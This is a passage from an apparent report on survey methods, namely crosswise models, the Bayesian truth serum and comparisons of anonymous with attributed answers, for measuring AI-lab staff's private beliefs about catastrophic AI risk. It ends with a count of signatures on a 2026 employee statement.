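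Researchers can instead test whether people understand the crosswise instructions and drop those who fail. This works only if understanding the instructions is unrelated to the belief. If the busiest engineers skim the instructions and are also the least worried about AI, removing them will make the lab's staff look more worried than they are.

### Correcting the estimate with a known answer

Atsusaka and Stevenson keep everyone in the sample and estimate how many answered at random. They add an anchor question, a second crosswise question whose sensitive statement is false for everyone. In a lab survey, the false statement could be "An AI system has already caused a catastrophe that killed at least 10 million people", paired with "My best friend was born in January, February or March".

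If everyone paid attention, 75% would answer "same" to the anchor question. If everyone answered at random, 50% would. The attentive share is therefore:

*attentive share = (share answering "same" to the anchor − 0.5) ÷ (0.5 − p)*

Suppose 70% answer "same" to the anchor. Then the attentive share is 0.20 ÷ 0.25 = 80%, and 20% of people answered at random. On the AI question itself, 58% answer "same", which the ordinary formula converts into a prevalence of 34%. To correct this, the researchers subtract half the random share and divide by the attentive share:

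*corrected prevalence = (0.34 − 0.10) ÷ 0.80 = 0.30*

Atsusaka and Stevenson make three assumptions. The first is that inattentive people pick each answer half the time, which researchers can arrange by randomizing the order of the options. The second is that the same share of people are attentive on both questions, so the anchor should be similar in length, subject and sensitivity. The third is that neither question affects answers to the other. This could be hard to guarantee here, because a statement about 10 million deaths might make people think harder about the risk, but researchers can randomize the order of the two questions and check whether the answers change. The formula estimates prevalence only among people who paid attention, so the estimate may not hold for all respondents if inattentive people have different views.

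The anchor needs its own harmless statement. If it reused the mother's birthday, a respondent who answered "different" to the anchor would reveal that their mother was born between January and March. Anyone with access to the data could then decode that person's answer about AI.

In simulations, the correction recovered the true figure where the ordinary formula didn't. Atsusaka and Stevenson also used it to reassess earlier research, drawing on 49 estimates from 21 studies. In many of the studies they examined, the difference between the crosswise and direct-question estimates would remain statistically significant only if fewer than 20% of respondents had answered at random.

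### Work since 2024

The extended crosswise model tests for people who always pick the same answer. Half the sample gets a harmless statement that is true for, say, 25% of people, and the other half gets its opposite, which is true for 75%. If 30% of a lab's staff hold the belief, 40% of the first half should answer "different" and 60% of the second half. The two figures add up to 100% whatever the prevalence is. If they were 46% and 64%, the extra 10 points would mean about 10% of people had answered "different" regardless of the statements. Random answers don't change the sum, so the design can't detect them.

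Sayed, Cruyff and colleagues (2024), in *The Extended Crosswise Model Adjusted for Random Answering*, applied this design to four surveys of doping among elite athletes. They had athletes memorise one of five numbers and say whether it reappeared on the next screen, instead of using birthdays. Between 9% and 13% of athletes seemed to answer "different" every time. To estimate how many answers were random, the researchers used a control question with a known correct answer, and gave less weight to people who finished very quickly.

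| Survey | Athletes | Uncorrected estimate of doping | Corrected for automatic "different" answers | Corrected for random answers as well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 354 | 16.6% | 13.0% | 5.5% |
| B | 325 | 37.4% | 35.7% | 28.0% |
| C | 915 | 25.1% | 21.3% | 16.1% |
| D | 813 | 16.1% | 12.9% | 10.7% |

The corrections lowered every estimate by at least a quarter, and survey A's by two-thirds. These corrections are rough, however. The control question asked whether people were licensed athletes, and some who were seem not to have known it. The corrected figure for survey A is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 0% to 18%. Sayed and colleagues recommend asking people to identify a picture instead, such as one of an aeroplane, because they are likely to be sure of the answer.

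An acceptable fit on the extended model can be misleading for attitudes too. *Controlling social desirability bias* describes a survey of campus Islamophobia in which the test found no systematic bias and the estimate was higher than the one from direct questioning. The researchers still couldn't tell whether the estimate was higher because students answered more candidly or because they answered more carelessly.

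*The Crosswise Model for Surveys on Sensitive Topics* (Gregori, De Jong and Pieters, 2025) provides a general framework for choosing the harmless statement and proposes new methods of statistical analysis. *Robustness against lying of the confidence interval for a fraction of population* (2026) considers people who lie even under the crosswise model. In its simulations, lying only slightly reduced the reliability of confidence intervals, the ranges that researchers report around an estimate. But the simulations gave the same importance to lies told out of shame and lies told to boast, and the paper calls its results preliminary. In a lab where product teams understate the danger and a much smaller safety team overstates it, the two kinds of lie would probably not balance.

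### Would AI researchers do better?

AI researchers should find the procedure easier than most people do. They are used to probability, and many will have come across differential privacy, which grew partly out of randomized response and adds random noise to group statistics to hide individuals' data. But nobody has tested these designs on AI researchers, and the evidence from other educated groups is mixed.

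Schnell and Thomas found larger gaps between crosswise and direct estimates in highly educated samples, such as students. Since educated people probably answer at random less often, the larger gap might reflect greater candour, but it might also reflect differences in the subjects that researchers ask students about. The Mainz students read the instructions more carefully than the Swiss panel and still produced false positives. In *Can detailed instructions and comprehension checks increase the validity of crosswise model*, Meisters, Hoffmann and Musch tested whether better explanations would help. According to Sagoe and colleagues, detailed instructions reduced false positives among highly educated people.

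Respondents can often follow the instructions without understanding how they protect privacy. Sagoe and colleagues describe a study of Swiss university students in which 97% applied the crosswise model correctly, but only 62% understood it and 67% thought it protected their privacy. Jerke, Johann and colleagues (2019) interviewed 20 academics in Germany, Switzerland and Britain. Most could follow the instructions, but many didn't understand the logic, and understanding the method was unrelated to honesty.

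A large survey of academics is the closest test of how such people behave. In *Handle with Care*, Jerke, Johann and colleagues (2020) used both lists and crosswise questions to ask about self-plagiarism and data manipulation, and concluded that researchers should avoid both methods or use them with great care. The harmless statements may be part of the problem. According to Sagoe and colleagues, these were about attending conferences and writing research proposals, whose true frequency is much harder to know than that of a birthday. The misconduct questions were also about behaviour that could end a career, so the results may not carry over to opinions about AI.

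Numerate respondents may also trust the method less than others do. An AI researcher can work out that answering "different" raises an observer's estimate of the chance that they hold the belief from 30% to 56%, and may decide that this reveals too much on a form that requires a company login. They would also notice if the employer's software could record a virtual coin flip, or if a harmless question appeared twice. Researchers could publish the calculation alongside the instructions, use birthdays instead of an on-screen device, and run the survey outside the company's systems. They would still need an anchor question, because even a respondent who understands the method can click at random to save time.

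## The Bayesian truth serum

List experiments and randomized response hide each person's answer, but many people misread the instructions. Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum instead lets researchers see each answer and pays people for honesty.

Forecasters are often paid more the closer their predictions come to what happens, but researchers can't pay people that way for views on AI risk. Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, argues that such payments fail for global catastrophes because experts have little reason to care about money that would arrive after the catastrophe. A prediction about the year 2100 would also be settled too late to pay anybody.

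Paying people when their answers match someone else's doesn't work either. Lehmann describes a game in which two strangers label the same picture and score if their labels agree. If the picture shows an Iberian lynx, a player who recognises the species is more likely to score by writing "lynx", because the other player probably won't know the exact species. In a lab where most staff play down the danger, paying for matches would reward others for doing the same. Prelec's rule instead rewards an answer that turns out to be more common than people expected.

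### The two scores

Each respondent accepts or rejects the 10% statement and then predicts what share of respondents will choose each answer. The first part of the score, the information score, depends on the answer:

*information score = ln(share who gave the answer ÷ share the group predicted)*

Here "ln" is the natural logarithm. The logarithm is positive if the answer was more common than the group predicted, negative if it was less common, and zero if the prediction was right. The group's prediction is the geometric mean of everyone's guesses. If two people guess 10% and 40%, it is the square root of 0.10 × 0.40, or 20%.

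The second part rewards accurate predictions. For each possible answer, the researchers multiply the actual share by ln(the respondent's prediction ÷ the actual share), then add up the results. A perfect prediction scores zero, and any other prediction scores less.

Suppose a lab has 200 staff, 80 of them (40%) say "yes" to the 10% statement, and everyone had predicted 25%.

| | "Yes" | "No" |
|---|---|---|
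| Share who gave the answer | 40% | 60% |
| Share the group predicted | 25% | 75% |
| Information score | ln(0.40 ÷ 0.25) = +0.47 | ln(0.60 ÷ 0.75) = −0.22 |
| Prediction score | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| Total | +0.42 | −0.28 |

Everyone made the same guess, so they all get the same prediction score: 0.40 × ln(0.25 ÷ 0.40) + 0.60 × ln(0.75 ÷ 0.60) = −0.05. Researchers can give the prediction score more or less weight. With equal weights, as here, everyone's scores always add up to zero, so the 80 people who said "yes" together gain what the other 120 lose.

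### Why believers expect more company

An engineer who holds the belief can't know in advance that "yes" will be surprisingly common. The theory assumes that people treat their own opinions as evidence about what others think.

Suppose staff think their lab is equally likely to be one where 60% of people hold the belief or one where 20% do. Believers are three times as common in the first kind of lab, so an engineer who holds the belief should put the chance of being in that kind at 75% and expect 0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 20% = 50% of colleagues to agree. By the same reasoning, an engineer who doesn't hold the belief should put that chance at one in three and expect about 33% of colleagues to hold it.

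If everyone answers and predicts honestly, the information scores are:

| | Score for "yes" | Score for "no" |
|---|---|---|
| Worried lab | +0.34 | −0.34 |
| Calm lab | −0.59 | +0.24 |

The believer, who thinks a worried lab is three times as likely as the alternative, expects to score +0.11 on average by saying "yes" and −0.19 by saying "no". The non-believer expects −0.28 for "yes" and +0.05 for "no". Both expect to score higher by telling the truth. An honest prediction also has the highest expected prediction score, so nobody can expect to gain by being the only one to lie. Game theorists call this a Bayesian Nash equilibrium.

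This works even when the belief is unpopular. An engineer who thinks only 15% of colleagues agree can still expect the others to guess a lower figure, because they don't have the engineer's own view as evidence.

The premise has some experimental support. *Validating Bayesian truth serum in large-scale online human experiments* (Frank, Cebrian and colleagues, 2017) describes an experiment in which online workers were asked to toss coins and report the results, with a small payment for each head reported. People who reported more heads predicted that others would report more heads too. Answers and predictions were linked in the same way in experiments with dice and about fair pay for a task. Some of the people who reported many heads were presumably cheating and expected others to cheat as well, but the theory requires only that answers and predictions be correlated.

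### What the theory takes for granted

In the example, all staff start with the same picture of how labs vary, which theorists call a common prior. Lehmann notes that in published data people often have very different starting views. Lab staff know their own teams much better than the rest of the company. A believer on a product team with unworried colleagues might expect 10% of the lab to hold the belief, while a non-believer on the safety team might expect 70%. Believers would then give lower estimates than non-believers, and might score better by lying.

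Prelec's version also needs many respondents. In a safety team of 40, each answer moves the result by 2.5 percentage points, so respondents affect the figure used to score them. Lehmann describes later versions that work with as few as three people.

The theory also assumes that people care only about their score. Lehmann distinguishes this from the case where an adviser cares what a policymaker does with the advice, which needs a different kind of mechanism. Many lab employees are closer to the adviser, because they may care much more about the survey's published result than about a few points on their score.

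### When believers keep quiet

Honest answers score highest only if other people also answer honestly. In the first example, 40% of staff held the belief, all of them said so, and the group had predicted 25%. If half the believers instead answer "no" and the predictions stay the same, only 20% say "yes". A "yes" then scores ln(0.20 ÷ 0.25) = −0.22 and a "no" scores ln(0.80 ÷ 0.75) = +0.06, so believers who hid their view score higher than those who admitted it.

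If three in eight believers hide their view, as in the lab in the first section, 25% say "yes". This matches the group's prediction, so both answers score zero and the payment gives people no reason to prefer either.

An answer's score depends as much on how many people were predicted to give it as on how many did. If 20% of staff say "yes" but staff had predicted only 10% because they expected many believers to stay silent, "yes" scores +0.69 and "no" scores −0.12. The rule therefore encourages believers to speak up when colleagues underestimate how many will do so, and discourages them when colleagues overestimate that number.

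In the extreme case, everyone says "no" whatever they believe, and everyone predicts that all the others will too. The answer is exactly as common as expected, so each person scores zero. When the two parts of the score are weighted equally, the average is also zero if everyone is honest, so the group as a whole loses nothing by concealing its beliefs. Lehmann cites several theorists who note that dishonest equilibria can give respondents payoffs at least as high as the honest one.

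An experiment on a related method shows that people can find such equilibria. Lehmann describes how Gao and colleagues paid online workers to play many rounds of a game that scored their reports against other players' reports. The players soon settled on false reports that paid more, and they were less truthful than a group who got a fixed fee. The researchers had shown them the payoffs, which made this strategy easy to spot. People who take a survey only once can't learn by repetition, but colleagues can discuss it before they answer.

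### Telling people that honesty pays

Researchers seldom explain the formula to participants. Frank and colleagues told participants that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had developed an algorithm for detecting truth-telling, and that the top-scoring third would get a bonus. Lehmann calls this the "intimidation method" and compares it to the bogus pipeline, an old technique in which psychologists tell people they are attached to a lie detector. People who believe the claim may become more honest whether or not anyone calculates a score, so most experiments on the serum test the effect of the claim.

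Telling people about the scoring has worked in some experiments. Weaver and Prelec planted invented names in their questionnaires and found that people who had been told about the scoring claimed to recognise fewer of them, even when the researchers paid people for every name they claimed to know. In another of their experiments, people who were asked hypothetically how much of their earnings they would donate said 77%, while people whose money was really at stake gave 44%. People who had been told about the scoring before answering the hypothetical question said 47%.

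Barrage and Lee got a weaker result with students who voted on whether to donate to a public good. According to Lehmann, 81% voted to donate when the vote was hypothetical and 40% when it was real. Among students told about the scoring, 66% voted to donate in the hypothetical vote. Warning students that people tend to overstate their generosity worked equally well.

Weaver and Prelec also tried the scoring without the claim. Participants saw their scores change during the survey and made fewer false claims as it progressed, but only 27 people took part.

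The claim would be awkward to make to lab staff, because many could look up the formula, put in 20% and 25%, and see that honest answers don't always earn the most. Lehmann points out that nobody can guarantee in advance that they will, and that in at least one study honest participants didn't maximise their earnings. Researchers could accurately say that truthful answers earn the most on average if other people are also truthful and the method's assumptions hold, but this is much less intimidating than saying that an algorithm detects lies.

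### Psychologists and their own research practices

Researchers have used the serum at least once to survey professionals about their own field. In 2012, Leslie John, George Loewenstein and Prelec reported a survey of academic psychologists at major American universities. They emailed 5,964 people and got 2,155 responses, though a third of those who started didn't finish. The survey asked whether respondents had ever engaged in ten questionable research practices, from leaving out some of a study's measures to falsifying data.

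The survey was anonymous, so the researchers couldn't pay people according to their scores. Instead, they gave money to a charity of each respondent's choice. A randomly selected group read that the size of the donation would depend on how truthful their answers were, according to a scoring method published in the journal *Science*, and got a link to the article. The control group read only that the researchers would make a donation for each respondent.

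| Practice | Admitted by the control group | Admitted under the truth serum |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving out some of a study's conditions | 27.7% | 27.4% |
| Excluding data after checking how this changed the results | 38.2% | 43.4% |
| Stopping data collection early because the desired result had appeared | 15.6% | 22.5% |
| Presenting an unexpected finding as one predicted from the start | 27.0% | 35.0% |
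| Falsifying data | 0.6% | 1.7% |

Across the nine practices other than falsifying data, admission rates averaged 33.0% in the control group and 36.6% under the serum. Only two of the ten differences, for stopping data collection early and for presenting an unexpected finding as predicted, were statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The serum seemed to have the largest effect on the practices that psychologists found hardest to defend, but this pattern weakened when the researchers left out falsifying data.

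Critics have mostly attacked the high totals. Klaus Fiedler and Norbert Schwarz objected in 2016 that the share of people who have ever done something doesn't measure how common it is in research. When they also asked German psychologists how often they did these things, the estimates were far lower. A follow-up by John and colleagues gives this objection some support. They offered attendees at a conference of behavioural researchers a choice from "never" to "frequently", and 64% of those who admitted to a practice chose "once or twice". Some of the practices can also be legitimate, such as leaving out one of two measures that gave the same result.

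When John and colleagues compared the two groups, they couldn't tell whether the higher rates came from the request to be truthful or from the money. They also relied on the more-is-better assumption. That assumption is fairly safe for falsifying data, because hardly any psychologist would falsely confess to it, but it isn't safe for beliefs about AI.

### Later tests

In Frank and colleagues' coin experiment, participants earned one cent for each head they reported. Nobody could check an individual's tosses, but about half of all tosses should have been tails. The 2,032 people in the control group reported 43% tails, and the 1,822 who had been told about the algorithm reported 47%. Telling people about the algorithm therefore removed a little over half of the apparent cheating. In the dice experiment, also showing people their scores as they answered made no significant further difference.

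Lehmann objects that coins are a poor test of the theory. Everyone already knows that about half of tosses come up tails, so someone's own toss is no evidence about other people's. The experiment is good evidence that the claim reduces petty cheating, but someone who loses a few cents by being honest is under far less pressure than someone who might lose a job.

*Incentives in surveys* (Baillon, Bleichrodt and Granic, 2022) used the serum in a large survey on health and well-being. Its payments had no effect when no answer was selected in advance. When answers were already ticked, the payments made people less likely to leave them unchanged on questions about well-being, but not on questions about health. Baillon and colleagues think that paid respondents put in more effort. In a survey on AI risk, extra effort would mainly help with people who haven't made up their minds.

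Two teams tested the serum in registered reports, in which a journal or reviewing body approves the plan before researchers collect any data. In 2022, Schoenegger and Verheyen, in *Taking A Closer Look At The Bayesian Truth Serum*, tried to repeat an earlier result of Schoenegger's. That experiment had found that the serum changed the answers to four of seven statements on subjects such as torture and free will. This time 706 British participants were divided at random between four groups:

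- a fixed fee only;
- a fee plus the chance of a £1 bonus for "quality";
- a fee with the prediction questions placed next to the statements;
- the full serum, with a £1 bonus for the top third.

The serum group's answers didn't differ significantly from the fixed-fee group's on any of the seven statements, though one difference came extremely close to the threshold. The psychologist Zoltan Dienes objected, in a review published with *Reassessing the use of the Bayesian Truth Serum* (Ostojic, 2022), that the average difference was only slightly smaller than the one the study was designed to detect. He therefore advised the researchers to reserve judgement about whether the serum works, and they did.

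Schoenegger and Verheyen also found weak signs that predicting other people's answers changes one's own. On one statement, the group who made predictions alongside their answers answered differently from the fixed-fee group, although the researchers hadn't planned this comparison. A survey of lab staff could avoid the problem by collecting everyone's own answers first and asking for predictions on a later page.

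*Does Truth Pay?* (Neville and Williams, 2025) reports the most discouraging result. The study asked 877 people to rate ten statements that many would be embarrassed to agree with, such as that some groups of people are inferior to others. The serum groups could win £0.50 in each of the survey's two parts by scoring in the top half. One of these groups got its first bonus between the two parts, to show that the researchers really did pay. The control group made the same predictions but got no bonus.

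Neville and Williams expected the serum to make people admit to more of these views, but the groups given it reported less agreement. On a scale from 10 to 50, agreement averaged 25.0 in the control group, 23.1 in the ordinary serum group and 22.9 in the early-bonus group. The gap between the control group and the two serum groups was about a third of a standard deviation (d = −0.36) and very unlikely to be due to chance.

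They offer two explanations. People who knew that an algorithm would score their honesty may have felt watched and given the answers they thought the researchers wanted. Or some of the statements may not have been embarrassing to agree with. Most of the sample was between 25 and 44, and for them it may be normal to say that younger people are more productive at work. Rejecting that statement under the serum could then reflect more careful thought.

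The results can't show which of these explanations is right, because nobody knows what the participants truly believed. The serum clearly changed the answers to only four of the ten statements. If the first explanation is right, it would be a serious problem in a lab, where staff already wonder who is reading their answers.

Prelec co-authored two of the most favourable studies, the one on invented names and the one on psychologists. He was not involved in the two registered reports, which found no benefit. Frank and colleagues' coin result is favourable and independent of Prelec, so the claim probably has some effect in some settings. Lehmann reviewed more than 25 mechanisms of this kind and thought the claim made answers slightly but consistently more accurate, but Neville and Williams later published a result that makes this harder to maintain.

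### A pound against a job

The serum doesn't hide respondents' answers, and like other payment schemes it makes a fully anonymous survey difficult. John and colleagues kept their survey anonymous by giving the money to charity, but this meant that psychologists who lied lost nothing personally.

The bonuses in these experiments are also tiny compared with what a lab employee could lose. Suppose an engineer earns £200,000 a year and sees a one-in-a-thousand chance that an honest answer will cost a year's pay. The expected loss is £200. If honesty raises the chance of winning a £1 bonus from 50% to 60%, the expected gain is 10p. The gain would exceed the expected loss only if the engineer put the chance of losing the pay below one in two million.

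Matching a £200 loss would take a bonus of £2,000. Paying that to the top-scoring half of 800 staff would cost £800,000. It might also make people more suspicious, since they could reasonably wonder why anyone would pay so much for their opinion.

Small payments make more sense for people with little at stake, such as academics with secure posts or retired officials.

### What people think their colleagues think

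Even without payment, the prediction question lets researchers compare what respondents predict with how the group answers, and so find out whether a profession misjudges its own opinion.

*What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) surveyed researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the field that produced today's language models, in May and June 2022. Respondents said whether they agreed with a series of statements about the field. At the end of each group of statements, they predicted what share of their colleagues would agree, choosing from five bands such as 20–40%. The survey team gave $10 to charity for each respondent, whatever their answers.

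A large majority rejected the idea that scaling up existing methods would be enough to solve practically any important problem in the field, but respondents thought the idea was much more popular than it was. They also greatly underestimated how many colleagues wanted to draw more on neighbouring disciplines. The largest group expected the most influential advances of the next decade to come from better ways of defining problems and tasks, but respondents had predicted that the most popular answer would be more hardware and data.

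Michael and colleagues suggest that people misjudge their field because they mostly talk to like-minded colleagues and hear the most prominent or controversial voices. Such misjudgments can arise without anyone hiding a view, but they can also give people a reason to hide one. For example, a young researcher who wrongly thinks that nobody else values a topic may avoid working on it.

The survey also included the statement that AI decisions could plausibly cause a disaster this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. According to Michael and colleagues, a substantial minority agreed. This statement is weaker than the 10% statement, because someone who puts the chance at 1% might well call such a disaster plausible.

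The sample was small, with answers from 327 people, about 5% of the survey's target group of active authors. It also leaned towards the United States, where 58% of respondents were based, compared with 35% of members of the field's main professional association. If enthusiasts for scaling were less likely to take part, the predictions may have been closer to the whole field's opinion than the answers were.

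Newer evidence about the people most worried about AI comes from smaller and less formal surveys. *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*, published in 2024, covers members of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good possible with limited resources and has many members who work on AI risk. It reports that they expected their community to favour longtermism, the view that influencing the far future should be a moral priority, but their own answers were spread fairly evenly, with slightly more on the negative side. *Big Picture AI Safety*, based on interviews with 17 experts in AI safety, describes the field as more divided on many important questions than an outsider might infer. *Community polls on alignment controversies II*, posted in July 2026, reports that people its organisers had talked to had very different intuitions about where the alignment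 community stood.

Suppose 40% of a lab's staff accept the 10% statement in a confidential survey, but staff predict on average that 15% will. Believers are probably less open at work than they were in the survey. If staff instead predict 60% and only 25% accept the statement, a few outspoken colleagues may have made worry seem more common than it is, or some believers may have denied their belief in the survey.

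To help tell these apart, researchers can use another part of the method of John and colleagues, who asked psychologists what share of their colleagues had engaged in each practice and what share of those would admit it. Lab staff could likewise estimate how many colleagues privately hold the belief and how many of those would say so in a survey. If 25% of staff accept the statement and staff estimate that 60% of believers would admit it, the estimated prevalence is 25 ÷ 0.60, or about 42%.

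The method depends heavily on respondents' guesses, which may be wrong. Only 1.7% of psychologists in the serum group admitted to falsifying data, but John and colleagues got 9% when they combined that figure with the two kinds of estimate. Most of the difference came from what psychologists suspected about other people. Since Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic, many staff will have heard that colleagues are secretly terrified, and they could produce a high estimate of concealment by repeating that story.

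Questions about colleagues are easier to answer than questions about oneself, since an engineer can say that most of the lab is worried without admitting to being worried. But these predictions reveal a little about the person making them, because people who hold a belief tend to give higher estimates of how common it is. Researchers should therefore protect the predictions as carefully as respondents' answers about themselves.

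A 2021 survey of people working on AI risk shows how expecting to be in a minority can affect someone who is about to answer. Before the results came out, readers of an online forum guessed them in *Predict responses to the existential risk from AI survey*. One reader assumed that a quarter of respondents would come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, known for its pessimism, and would put the risk at 40% on average, while the rest would average 10%. The reader noted that the resulting overall average, 17.5%, was some way from their own view.

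In a comment on *Existential risk from AI survey results*, a respondent said they had assigned a 65% probability to outcomes that they expected reputable colleagues to put at only 10%. They felt odd about it and had wondered whether the answer would make them or the community look weird. They gave their true figures anyway, and mentioned thinking the survey was anonymized.

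## Comparing anonymous with attributed answers

One respondent gave a 65% probability and mentioned thinking the survey was anonymous. They might have given a lower number if their name had been attached. Researchers can measure how much attribution changes answers by asking the same question in anonymous, confidential and attributed forms.

### An experiment with random attribution

Suppose researchers ask 1,200 lab staff to accept or reject the 10% statement, and randomly give each person one of three paper forms. The attributed form asks for a name and says that the researchers will publish every name and answer online. The confidential form also asks for a name but promises to keep it secret. The anonymous form has no name or serial number, and people drop it into a box. In these invented results, 22% of the attributed group accept the statement, compared with 28% of the confidential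 group and 35% of the anonymous group.

Because people were assigned to groups at random, each group should contain about the same share of believers. The 13-point gap between the anonymous and attributed forms must therefore come from the forms themselves or from chance. With 400 people in each group, the gap has a standard error of about 3 points, less than half that of the comparison between a list and a direct question in the earlier example. The answers contain less noise because respondents don't have to count statements or think about a mother's birthday.

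The gap between anonymous and attributed answers measures the effect of publishing names, which isn't quite the same as sensitivity bias. If staff suspect that the paper forms carry hidden marks, they may shade their answers on all three forms, and the gap will understate the bias. The confidential form helps show whom people are worried about. A large drop between the anonymous and confidential forms suggests that they don't trust the researchers, while a large drop between the confidential and attributed forms suggests that they fear the public or their employer.

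People may also quit the survey when they learn that their names will be published. Suppose 400 people get the attributed form and 140 of them hold the belief. If 80 believers and 20 non-believers quit and everyone else answers truthfully, 60 of the remaining 300 people, or 20%, will report the belief. That is 15 points below the anonymous group's 35%, although nobody lied. If all 100 quitters were believers, the true share would be 40%, and if none were, it would be 15%. The anonymous figure lies inside that range, so these results couldn't show that anyone had given a false answer.

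Researchers can reduce this problem by telling everyone at the start that they may have to answer under their own name, and assigning the anonymous or attributed form only to those who agree. This keeps the groups comparable, but the sample then excludes people who would never put their name to a view about AI risk.

### Comparing statements that already exist

Collecting what people have already said takes much less work than running a new survey. DeepMind staff have talked to reporters anonymously, and other researchers have posted their estimates under their own names. If the anonymous remarks express more alarm, fear of the employer may not be the reason, because the two sets of remarks come from different people.

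Anonymous and attributed statements come from different people. Those who contact a reporter may be unhappier than their colleagues, and those who post estimates under their own names may enjoy public argument. The two groups have also usually answered different questions, and an anonymous complaint about a contract can't be compared with a named forecast of extinction. Even when the question is the same, the gap between their answers reflects both the effect of being named and the differences between the groups, and collecting more statements doesn't separate the two.

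### What names do to people's answers

In *Political Correctness, Social Image, and Information Transmission*, Braghieri (2024) randomly assigned students at the University of California, San Diego to answer contentious social and political questions either in private or expecting fellow students to see their answers. Students who expected an audience reported different attitudes on the sensitive questions. Public answers also revealed less about students' attitudes than private ones did, and audiences only partly took this into account.

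The design would suit academics, whose main audience is also their peers. The size of the effect is harder to apply to AI researchers, because students on one campus probably agree on which answer to a political question is acceptable, whereas AI researchers disagree about whether 1% or 20% is the embarrassing estimate of AI risk. An expert can also avoid giving a number by talking about uncertainty, which an agree-or-disagree form doesn't allow.

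Economic forecasters are a closer match, because they are experts who publish numbers under their own names. *Macroeconomic forecasts and microeconomic forecasters* (Lamont, 2002) studied the predictions that named economists gave to *Business Week*. As forecasters became older and more established, their predictions moved further from everyone else's and became less accurate. *Rational Bias in Macroeconomic Forecasts* (Laster, Bennett and Geoum, 1999) found that the forecasters whose pay depended most on publicity departed furthest from the consensus. Both results suggest that answering under their own names can lead people away from the consensus as well as towards it.

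In 1997 Tom Stark repeated Lamont's test on the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia's Survey of Professional Forecasters, which doesn't reveal who made which forecast. His results contradicted Lamont's, as would be expected if publishing names caused the pattern Lamont found. But Stark was comparing two existing surveys with different members, so other differences between them could explain the results.

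Surveys on AI risk need to compare the whole spread of anonymous and attributed answers, because exaggeration in opposite directions can leave the median unchanged. Suppose five researchers privately put the chance of catastrophe at 5%, 8%, 10%, 12% and 15%, and publicly at 1%, 5%, 10%, 30% and 60%. In both cases the median is 10%, and three of the five would agree that the chance is at least 10%. Asking whether it is at least 50% would detect the exaggeration at the top, and asking whether it is at least 2% would detect the exaggeration at the bottom. Researchers may also be freer to exaggerate in this field, since an economist's forecast can be checked against official figures within a year or so and a forecast for 2100 can't.

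Central bankers provide evidence of how people doing the same job respond when their audience changes. Until 1993, members of the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets American interest rates, believed that staff erased the tapes of their meetings after writing the minutes. That autumn they learned that transcripts existed, and the Federal Reserve soon agreed to publish them with a five-year delay. Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018), in *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC*, used software that sorts speech by topic to compare meetings before and after the change. They reasoned that publication should affect newer members more than veterans, because newer members had more of a reputation to build.

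"Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC" found evidence that publishing transcripts of the Federal Reserve committee's meetings made newer members both prepare more thoroughly and conform more. A measure of how much each speaker influenced later discussion suggested that the better preparation mattered more. If an AI researcher puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 20% anonymously and 8% under their own name, the lower number could therefore reflect either pressure from colleagues or more careful thought, and comparing the two answers can't show which. The committee's results also may not carry over to surveys, because its members were talking to one another in a meeting led by a chair.

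People who answer anonymously have less reason to lie, but also less reason to answer carefully. *Complete anonymity compromises the accuracy of self-reports* (Lelkes, Krosnick and colleagues, 2012) describes three studies of college students. Complete anonymity sometimes made the students report more undesirable things about themselves, which most researchers would have taken as a sign of honesty. But it consistently made their reports less accurate and led them to put less effort into the questionnaire.

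Careless answers to the anonymous form could create a gap between the two forms even if nobody conceals anything. Suppose 22% of a lab's staff hold the belief and the attributed form gives 22%. If a fifth of the people with the anonymous form tick yes or no at random, that form gives 0.8 × 22 + 0.2 × 50, or about 28%, and the six-point difference looks like concealment. Researchers could check whether the anonymous group answered less carefully by including on every form a statement that nobody could truthfully accept. The problem should be worse for questions that ask for a probability than for those that ask for a political opinion, because a considered probability takes more work.

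### The Pacing the Frontier statement

The largest public record of named and anonymous opinion among lab staff is the list of signatures on *Pacing the Frontier*. Two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, organised it and published it on 28 July 2026, according to Notebookcheck's *OpenAI and Anthropic staff ask Washington to slow AI down*. The signers ask the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They warn of "a real risk" that AI capabilities will accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the systems, but they don't give a number for that risk or mention extinction.

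This wording lets people with very different beliefs sign. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger thezvi praises the drafting because a person can support preparing a brake without believing that anyone should use it or taking a particular view of the danger. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whom thezvi quotes, complains that the text is "softpedaling". In *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026), Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network says that many of the signers he had talked to didn't want a pause.

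Some signers left comments that show a range of views on AI risk. Elizabeth Edwards-Appell of Anthropic calls building machines smarter than people, without knowing how to control them, "objectively, an insane and suicidal thing to do". Jeremy Hadfield, also of Anthropic, doesn't think the current pace is dangerous yet. Nate Kratzer of Meta thinks the most likely outcomes are good, and Danny Sawyer of Google believes a rushed attempt to pace AI could do more harm than good. Since all four signed, a signature doesn't indicate whether someone accepts the 10% statement.

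Several of the people who spoke about catastrophe that September had signed under their own names in July, including Jacob Coxon, Evan Hubinger, Drake Thomas, Neel Nanda and Jason Wolfe. Hubinger gave a figure above 10% and Wolfe said he didn't know his probability of extinction, but their signatures don't show this difference.

### Counting the signatures

In *Pacing the Frontier*, the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) saved a copy of the list late on 28 July. Of its 1,134 entries, 867 carry a name and 267 (24%) read "Anonymous". Every entry lists an employer, so the anonymous signers can be counted by company. Andrew Trask collected the staff numbers below from LinkedIn on the same day, and thezvi reprints them.

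| Employer | Signers | Anonymous | Anonymous share of signers | Staff on LinkedIn | Signers as a share of staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 128 | 24% | 5,567 | 9.6% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 58 | 18% | 10,473 | 3.2% |
| Google | 191 | 67 | 35% | 10,219 (DeepMind only) | 1.9% |
| Meta | 62 | 11 | 18% | no figure | no figure |
| Others | 18 | 3 | 17% | no figure | no figure |
| **All** | 1,134 | 267 | 24% | | |

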